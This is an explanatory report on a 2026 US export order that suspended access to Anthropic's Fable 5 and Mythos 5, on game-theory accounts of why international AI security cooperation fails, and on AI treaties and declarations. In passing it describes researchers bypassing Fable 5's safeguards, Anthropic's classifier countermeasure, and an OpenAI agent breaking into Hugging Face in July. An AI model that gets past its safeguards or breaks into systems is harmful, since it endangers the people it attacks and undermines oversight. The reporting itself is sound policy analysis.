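On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted Glasswing partners.

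Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either version to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore needed the same licence to give access to a German bank, a Russian intelligence agency or its own foreign employees.

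Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs an export licence. A contributor to Lawfare notes that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that all customers lost access, and a letter from five U.S. senators (2026) confirms it. Crisanto and colleagues instead write that only foreign users did, which was what the order required. Anthropic's older models stayed online. These should have included Mythos Preview, unless Mythos 5 had already replaced it.

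The government has never fully explained its decision. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic found no specific details in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

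The government had a case for acting fast. Anthropic itself had argued in April that these abilities were too dangerous for general release, so a gap in a public model's safeguards deserved urgent attention. Even the worldwide scope had some logic, because an intelligence agency could rent the model through a front company in a friendly country. But the order left American citizens free to use both models, so on paper it did nothing about American criminals.

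Anthropic called the finding narrow. It tested several less capable models, including some from competitors, and reported that they could find the same flaws. No developer can yet prevent every bypass, so Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

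Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and so had an interest in playing down a weakness. Critics had already accused it of exaggerating the dangers of Mythos to attract attention. Still, the experts' support and Anthropic's specific claims about other models make its account of the bypass fairly credible. The government may have had secret evidence of a greater danger, but it has not published any.

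The two sides disagreed less about whether governments should be able to block unsafe models. Anthropic says they should, under a law with a fair process and clear technical standards. No such law existed in June. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary reviews, so the Commerce Department used export rules that had never covered this kind of case.

Those rules fit poorly, because a customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the model. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, though this argument is weak, according to the Harvard essay. A customer with employees in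 Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling less urgent.

### How access came back

The government restored access for American organisations first. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*), and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department now decided who could use the model, whereas Anthropic had made that decision itself for its strongest model at the time in April.

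The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to reach other countries. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore access for Glasswing's international partners and the remaining American ones. The foreign defenders who had waited eight weeks to join the programme had to wait again, while some American partners already had access.

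To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It made no such promises to other governments in the announcement, even though Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

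Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The review was officially voluntary, but OpenAI's experience suggests that "approve" was accurate. On 26 June, at the government's request and without a published order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and shared the partners' names with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step.

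Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on what makes a bypass serious. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate four things:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it allows
- how much work an attacker would need to use it
- how easily others could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale wouldn't bind any government, but officials would find it harder to treat a minor bypass as an emergency, and companies would find it harder to dismiss a serious one. It would work better if governments helped write it, since developers have an interest in low scores.

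### Sovereign access risk

Twelve days after the order, Australia's banking and insurance regulator, APRA, warned about "sovereign access risk", the risk that a foreign government's decision cuts off an AI service that a firm or country depends on. Maguire (2026) reports that APRA cited the American restrictions as an example. An ordinary outage usually affects one supplier, so a bank can switch to another, but a government can restrict every supplier in its territory. A bank that uses both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore has less protection than it seems.

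European politicians had feared an order like this for some time. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes it as the first effective use of what some had called an American "kill switch". *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that French and Dutch politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, called for AI that Europe controls.

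The order also worked against the administration's own trade policy. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) points out that the administration wanted other countries to adopt American AI. The five senators, writing on 3 August, feared that customers would turn to Chinese models instead. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the order, but the rise only shows what investors expected.

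The senators' better example is the July break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent. Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because safeguards kept American models from helping much. The effect was similar to a government cutting off a defender's access in the middle of an incident, though no government had done so. Trusted Access for Cyber is supposed to solve this problem, but only for defenders who sign up before an attack.

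The immediate harm from the June order seems to have been limited. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, defenders still had other capable models, and the senators named no attack that had succeeded because of the gap. The greater harm is that foreign banks and governments now have to plan for another such order. They could keep a copy of an open-weight model, which no government can switch off, though it would probably be several months behind the best closed models. Building a comparable model at home would take much longer.

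In October Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by introducing three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Better identity checks should give more defenders access. If the checks also record nationality, they would make it easier for Anthropic to obey another order like the one in June by cutting off only foreigners. American customers, who lost access along with everyone else in June, would then have less reason to object.

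## Why can cooperation fail when every party would gain from it?

In June 2026 the US government, Anthropic and the foreign defenders waiting for Mythos 5 all wanted attackers to find fewer open flaws, but they still hindered each other. Mistrust or incompetence can explain such a failure, but it can also happen without either. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes several ways sensible governments can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another.

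### Two states and their secret flaws

Suppose two rival states each find a different flaw in software they both use. Each can report its flaw to the software maker, which then issues a patch, or keep it secret and use it to spy. As an invented example, say each patch is worth 3 to each state, because it makes hospitals and banks in both countries safer, but a state that reports its flaw loses 4, because it gives up a way into its rival's networks. Each state is then worse off by 1 if it reports its own flaw, whatever the other does, even though both would gain 2 if both reported.

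| | State B discloses | State B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| State A discloses | 2 for each | −1 for A, 3 for B |
| State A withholds | 3 for A, −1 for B | 0 for each |

If state B discloses, state A gets 2 by disclosing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by disclosing and 0 by withholding. Withholding is A's dominant strategy, because it is better by 1 whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both states withhold and get 0 when they could each have had 2, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to disclose doesn't solve it, because each state would still gain 1 by breaking its promise.

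Repetition can solve it. Suppose the states find new flaws every month, and each discloses until it catches the other withholding, then never discloses again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's. Let k be the number of months before the other side notices cheating. A state that always discloses gets 2 a month, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets 3 a month for k months and then nothing, worth 3(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). Disclosing is at least as good as cheating when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ^k), which means

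δ^k ≥ 1/3.

For honest disclosure to be worthwhile, a government's monthly discount factor, δ, must be at least 1/3 if the other side notices cheating after one month, and at least about 0.913 if it takes twelve months. For a government with a δ of 0.9, honest disclosure is worth 20, while cheating would earn 3 if its rival noticed after a month and about 21.5 if its rival took a year. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives a general version of this condition, which gives the same one-month threshold of 1/3 when applied to the example's payoffs.

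Cooperation can survive a year's delay in detecting that a state has withheld something, provided states value a payoff a year away at least a third as much as the same payoff today. Most governments probably would, unless they expected the arrangement to collapse. The bigger problem is that the withholding may never be detected. If B reports nothing this month, A can't tell whether B found nothing or kept what it found. If A would never find out, B has no incentive to disclose, however patient it is. The punishment is also severe, since one mistaken accusation ends the cooperation permanently.

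AI could make cooperation easier or harder. When models find security flaws quickly, other states will struggle to believe a technically advanced state that reports none, so they may catch cheating sooner. But a state that cheats can also collect more flaws to use before it is caught.

### Doubt instead of temptation

Suppose instead that closing both flaws is worth an extra 2 to each state, because an attacker who needs only one way in loses little when just one flaw is closed. Each state then gets 4 if both disclose, and the other payoffs stay the same. A now does better by disclosing if it expects B to disclose (4 instead of 3), but it should still withhold if it expects B to withhold.

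This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In this version, A should disclose if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do so. Neither state wants to cheat a partner who cooperates, so reassurance helps more than threats of punishment. A state could reassure the other by disclosing a few flaws first, or by publishing its rules for deciding which flaws to keep secret.

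Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that cooperation is more likely when each side loses little if it is exploited and expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI makes the two hard to tell apart, because a model that scans software for flaws does much the same work for a defender as for an attacker. A government that acquires more of this capacity to protect itself may therefore alarm its rivals.

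The stag hunt probably describes governments that mainly fear the same criminals, and they should be able to share warnings once they have some reason to trust each other. It fits rivals with different goals less well. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States defends, which makes meaningful arms control impossible. If so, the rivals have no shared gain to pursue and neither game applies. However, an analysis in War on the Rocks finds, from a wide range of cases, that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. "Impossible" also seems too strong for AI-enabled crime, since two governments can disagree about the world order while both wanting to protect their hospitals from ransom attacks. They may not be equally concerned, though, if the criminals attack only one of them.

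### Weakest links and best shots

With more than two states, the outcome also depends on how their efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several kinds of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them. The supply of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, as with a city wall that is only as useful as its lowest point, while the supply of a best-shot good depends on the largest contribution.

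AI security involves both weakest-link and best-shot goods. Stopping stolen money is close to a weakest-link good, because thieves need only one payment company that will move it without checks. Finding a flaw in widely used software is close to a best-shot good, because one finder is enough for everyone to get the patch. But installing the patch depends on thousands of separate organisations.

A weakest-link good requires every party to do its part, so it can fail even when each party is fairly reliable. Suppose 24 jurisdictions (countries or territories with their own laws) must all enforce a rule, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all 24 enforce it is 0.95^24, or about 29%. For a 90% chance, each would have to be about 99.6% reliable. A best-shot good needs only one party to succeed. If each of the 24 had an independent 10% chance of finding a dangerous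 flaw, the chance that at least one found it would be about 92%.

Jurisdictions copy each other's laws and respond to the same pressure, so their decisions are not independent, and the chance that all of them comply could be well above 29%. Even so, the average compliance rate, here 95%, is a poor measure of how safe anyone is.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's distinction to computer security. In the best-shot case, the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free ride. In the weakest-link case, nobody can free ride, because a participant that slacks also lowers its own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot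 goods.

That is more encouraging than the 29% suggests, but only up to a point. In a weakest-link system, nobody has a reason to do more than the least motivated participant. A larger group is more likely to include somebody with high costs or little to lose, so Varian concludes that these systems become less reliable as the group grows. For AI, this implies that a few rich states and companies will find most of the flaws, while protection against laundering depends on countries that gain little from providing it. Helping those countries may therefore improve safety more than further spending by rich states and companies.

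Varian also adds an attacker. If defence costs less relative to the defender's potential loss than attack costs relative to the attacker's potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If defence costs more by that measure, the defender has to make the greatest effort he can and the attacker keeps attacking. A full attack that costs a few hundred dollars in computing makes the second case more likely, unless AI makes defence cheaper just as quickly.

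The pure weakest-link model overstates how much one careless country exposes the others, because a bank in another country still has its own defences. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) covers a milder "weaker-link" case, in which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still count. It finds that suitable institutions can produce more cooperation in this case than states would by choosing separately.

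### Agreeing on the terms

The payoff table contains only one way to cooperate, but real agreements can have many terms. Fearon argues that governments almost always have to bargain over which deal to adopt before they can enforce it. Suppose both states accept disclosure in principle, but each wants to exempt the software that matters most to its own spies. Both would prefer either version to no deal, but they may still go years without one because each can hold out in the hope that the other gives in first.

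Caring more about the future can make it harder for governments to reach an agreement, although earlier theorists mostly thought it made cooperation easier. It makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes governments bargain harder, because good terms will benefit them for longer and they mind waiting less. In one of Fearon's examples, a state is 20% better off winning the argument than accepting the worse deal, and both governments discount the future by 10% a year. On the most pessimistic assumptions, his formula gives an average delay of one year, with a 63% chance that they agree within that time. If they discounted the future by only 5% a year, the average delay would be two years.

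Lopsided deals are also harder to keep. If one state in the running example got 1.5 a month from the deal instead of 2, and cheating still paid 3, that state would keep the deal only if δ^k were at least 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Historical cases fit Fearon's theory reasonably well. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He was treating an expensive arms race as a contest over which side could hold out longer. But Fearon had no good way to measure how much governments discount the future, so these cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. His result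 also depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are available. In standard models, sides that can compromise between those deals and know each other's limits agree immediately.

Joint economic sanctions seem to fail for a different reason. Drezner (2000) finds that they fail because private firms evade them or governments backslide, rather than because governments can't agree on terms. The sanctions on North Korea mostly fit this finding, since the main problem has been enforcement, although Russia reopened the bargaining over terms in 2024.

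Fearon's model predicts that governments will bargain hardest over AI rules that they expect to last and think they can check. Where they can't check compliance, they have little reason to bargain seriously, so the model predicts vague statements or no negotiations at all. The record of past negotiations therefore understates enforcement problems, because it omits the talks that those problems prevented. Short-term agreements with a narrow purpose, such as sharing warnings about one model, should be the quickest to reach. A large group of countries can threaten to go ahead without a holdout, but the threat is weak against a country that is home to the leading AI developers.

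### What a good compliance record can hide

Governments keep most of their international agreements. Some scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little, and that most breaches come from vague texts, weak administration or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, think this inference is wrong, because governments may be keeping agreements that require little of them. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She hears about as few mistakes at their concerts as at those in a district that made no cuts. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras have probably switched to easier music.

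States can also choose less demanding agreements. Downs and colleagues measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose each state in the running example finds ten flaws, wants to keep two for spying and would report the other eight anyway. States would comply fully with a treaty that covered only those eight, but it would not change their behavior.

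Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more profitable. In a numerical example by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. They can sustain a 5% cut by threatening to punish cheating for two periods. Even if they threaten to punish it forever, they can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Their historical evidence supports the same conclusion. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Most cuts in the gases that damage the ozone layer came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty meant to reduce them. When governments agreed on much stricter trade rules in the 1990s, they also took away each country's power to veto a ruling against itself. Treaties at the end of the Cold War are exceptions because they cut arsenals deeply with little formal enforcement, though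 the Soviet political system was changing at the time.

If AI commitments mostly require what developers and governments already do, compliance should be excellent, but that will be little evidence of whether the same parties would accept a limit that went against their interests. It's hard to measure precisely how much a commitment changes behavior. Company practice on testing and access changed several times in 2026 alone, so nobody can be sure what a signatory would have done without the commitment. Shallow agreements can still be worth having, particularly in a stag hunt, where each party wants to cooperate as long as it expects the others to. There, a common format for warnings or a reliable contact may be most of what is missing.

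### Approval at home

The payoff table gives each state a single set of gains and losses. In practice, the gain of 3 goes to hospitals, banks and ordinary users, while the loss of 4 falls on an intelligence agency. A treaty that benefits the country can therefore harm the one agency whose cooperation it needs.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with foreign governments but must also win approval at home, whether formally from a legislature or informally from others whose support is essential. A deal is possible only if some set of terms can win approval at home on both sides. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements but could not get them approved at home.

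The need for domestic approval can also help a negotiator. She can say that her legislature would reject anything less, and the other side can't easily tell whether she is bluffing. Such uncertainty about the other side's limits is one reason governments hold out, which is the problem Fearon describes.

Putnam's account implies that AI agreements will fail most often where the benefits are spread across the public and the burdens fall on a ministry, agency or company that can in effect veto them. Even finding out what a government wants can be difficult. The US administration, for example, tried to blacklist Anthropic and to use its model at the same time. The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any failed negotiation afterwards, since somebody at home usually objected, but it is much harder to predict whose objection will count. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011)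 also challenges the theory with archival evidence.

### Monitoring that reveals too much or too little

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring can endanger the state that accepts it. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The repeated game omits this danger and includes only the benefit of better monitoring, which is that states notice cheating sooner.

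In their model, one state might secretly build weapons and another wants to check. The checks have to be good enough that cheating would probably come to light. They also can't reveal so much that the checking state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. That leaves three possibilities:

- If the checking state can see enough from outside, the two can make a deal without inspections.
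- If it needs inspections, and some level of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough, they can make a deal with inspections.
- If no level is both, there is no deal, even though both states would prefer one.

The model implies that without the danger to security, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because inspectors could watch closely enough to detect it. This strong conclusion depends on the assumptions that inspections cost little and that detection leads to a response.

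Between the world wars, the great powers faced this trade-off. They limited large warships because these took years to build and spies could see them under construction. They failed to limit aircraft because civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have detected the switch. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stores were. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein had a more personal reason to resist inspections, because inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that protected him while the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

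The naval treaties worked less well than this account suggests. Downs and colleagues cite a Japanese cruiser that exceeded its announced size by 20%, and historical research that found the United States missed most of Japan's violations. American officials did little even about some violations they knew of, for domestic political reasons, and detecting cheating does not protect a state that fails to respond. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that spies could miss small excesses, which the British considered marginal.

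Coe and Vaynman give cyber weapons as an example of something harder to limit than warships. In the running example, A's inspectors would have to search B's intelligence agency to check that B keeps no secret flaws. They would learn the flaws that B uses, perhaps against A, and could patch them the same day. From outside, A would see only what B chose to disclose. It is hard to think of any level of inspection that would satisfy both states.

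Frontier models may be somewhat easier to monitor. A large data centre is hard to hide, and anyone can test a model that is on public sale. But inspectors who studied a model closely enough to verify its safeguards might also learn how to copy it or get around them. States also don't want to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, and most customers use frontier models for ordinary work.

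The remedies Coe and Vaynman suggest include better sensors and a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. For a 1987 nuclear treaty, US and Soviet negotiators used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. A neutral monitor depends on keeping spies out, but US intelligence reportedly got into the UN's inspection teams in Iraq.

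### What changes when companies can act

None of these models treats companies as independent players, although leaders in Putnam's model may need companies' approval and Drezner counts private firms among those who undermine sanctions. This was a serious omission in 2026, because companies owned the AI models that found flaws fastest.

In the running example, suppose there is a 75% chance that a company soon finds and reports any flaw that a state keeps secret. Withholding then gains the state only 0.25 on average instead of 1, because it will probably lose the flaw anyway. A disclosure treaty is also worth less to each state, 0.5 instead of 2, because companies would report most of the flaws without one. Private research could therefore do more than diplomacy to get common flaws reported, leaving governments to negotiate over the few that only their own agencies can find.

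This assumes that companies report what they find. Companies have their own rivals and customers, and their choices can recreate the problem that states face, as when OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 undercut Anthropic's caution over Mythos Preview. A treaty between states wouldn't have bound either company until a government wrote it into domestic law or a licence. A government that negotiates on AI is partly making promises about how its companies will behave. It may not control them, so its foreign partners have to judge whether it can keep those promises.

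## What have governments agreed on AI security, and why does so little of it bind them?

By December 2026 governments had negotiated two treaties relevant to the misuse of AI, along with a larger number of declarations, dialogues and expert networks. The treaties can create legal duties, but one mainly protects human rights and the other covers cybercrime in general. Every arrangement that deals directly with dangerous AI models is voluntary.

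| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it obliges them to do | Does it cover security? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Mostly European states; the US, Canada and Japan have also signed | Respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | Members may exempt national security, and defence is outside it | A conference of the members, based on their own reports |
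| UN cybercrime convention | About 70 states signed in October 2025, without the US | Outlaw hacking and online fraud, and share electronic evidence | Yes, but only as crime | A conference of the members |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Nothing | Civilian uses of AI only | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Nothing | Civilian uses of AI only | Nobody |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Nothing | Yes, through tests of dangerous abilities | Nobody, though members can compare results |
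| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nine governments and nine companies on the fullest list of governments | Nothing legally; signatories promise testing, shutdown mechanisms and alerts | Yes, including cyberattacks and biological weapons | Nobody |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Nothing legally; they agreed to talk and to set up the channel | Perhaps, since neither has publicly defined an incident | Nobody |

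### The two treaties

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must keep their own use of AI, and that of companies acting for them, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address AI risks from other private companies, but can choose how.

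Countries that join the convention need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. A government could therefore use AI to stockpile secret software flaws without breaking the convention. The text isn't aimed at criminals either, so it would do little about an attack like the one in Mexico or about North Korea's fake job applicants. The security and defence exemptions probably made the convention easier to accept for states with large intelligence services. The United States, Britain and Israel all signed on the first day. Signatories have to apply the convention only once they have ratified it and it has taken effect, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council.

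The UN cybercrime convention addresses the problem more directly. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Members must criminalize hacking, online fraud and laundering the proceeds, preserve electronic evidence when another member asks, and run a 24-hour contact point. These duties apply whatever tool the criminal used, so new AI models won't make them outdated.

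A treaty on sharing evidence could help in a case like the Mexican breach, where American companies held some of the records, but the United States did not sign the UN convention in Hanoi. The country belongs to an older cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, which China and Russia have never joined. Human-rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use the UN convention to pursue critics abroad, or security researchers who break into systems only to report the flaws. The UN convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Even then, a member can refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security, and a government that tolerates the criminals could refuse on those grounds.

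### Evidence and discussion at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on the technology's risks and benefits, but does not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting at which every member state can speak. Both are limited to civilian uses of AI, so they can study criminals who misuse a commercial model, but probably not a military hacking unit that misuses it in the same way. Neither body can inspect a company or demand its data. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

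António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants to build on this with firmer arrangements. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier models and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he insisted accountability must reach the companies that build the models.

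Guterres can propose a framework but can't make any state join it. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do almost all the persuading. The United States will be hard to persuade, since its president had rejected global regulation days earlier.

### The institutes and the Paris Call

The most practical cooperation is among the government bodies that test AI models. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart belong to it, but China was not among the founders. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, which should make it harder for a developer to dismiss one country's bad result as a quirk of the test. However, the network can't order a developer to submit a model or to hold one back.

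The Paris Call adds political promises to this technical work. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, so the Dutch list is probably more recent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral appear on both lists.

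The versions also differ on verification. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the matters needing urgent results, while the Canadian text mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. This changes little in practice, because no version specifies who would verify what.

Some of the commitments are fairly specific. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down any model they control, even during training. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

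Other commitments are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support independent testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can comply without changing what it does. They promise strict compliance with safety standards, but each country's authorities set or recognise those standards, so a developer in a country with lax rules has promised little. On sharing warnings, the signatories only recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They acknowledge the danger that people will strip safeguards from open-weight models, but the promised shutdown mechanisms can't stop downloaded copies from running.

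The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That seems right, because much of the Call describes what the signatories already did, which makes it a shallow agreement by the measure that Downs and colleagues use. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving AISI access to their models well before November.

The missing signatories matter at least as much as the loose wording. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The Call covers two of the leading American developers but neither of the governments with the most power over frontier models.

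### What the United States and China announced in September

The United States and China began this year's AI talks as part of their trade talks. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced the first AI dialogue within those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The trade talks gave the two governments a channel that already worked, but either side may be tempted to bargain with AI warnings as it would with tariffs, and officials who know trade policy may know little about cyberattacks.

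At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost the same, though the White House expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese government "in" November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House also called the technology "super intelligence" and claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use that term. China's statement still called it AI. The name is unimportant, but an American claim that the leaders agreed on something is evidently not enough to show that China sees it the same way.

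Neither statement defines an incident, nor does the brief Chinese report in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The term could mean a model that escapes its developer's control, an attack by criminals or an attack that one government suspects the other of ordering. China's account of the talks came closest to addressing AI-enabled threats. In that account, as reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told US President Donald Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

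The summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts told CBS News that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The channel could do the same if officials use it. If a power company in one country were attacked from servers in the other, a quick call might establish that the other country's government wasn't responsible. But neither government is obliged to answer the call or tell the truth.

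### Differing accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump also spoke of agreeing on the need for some "joint guardrails", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported, but gave no details.

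Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said the rule applied to "major" military actions. A rule for every decision would cover a drone choosing a target, whereas a rule for major actions might require only that a person order the campaign.

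Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. The leaders may well have reached some understanding, since China's public position on human control is similar. But with no text and two possible meanings, it gives neither side much to hold the other to. It also has little to do with criminals, who were not part of the bargain Bessent described.

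Bessent thought competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. That's plausible, mainly because both sides would give up so little. Neither government is likely to want software to start a war by itself.

### The chip rule

Competition over computer chips is harder to set aside. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

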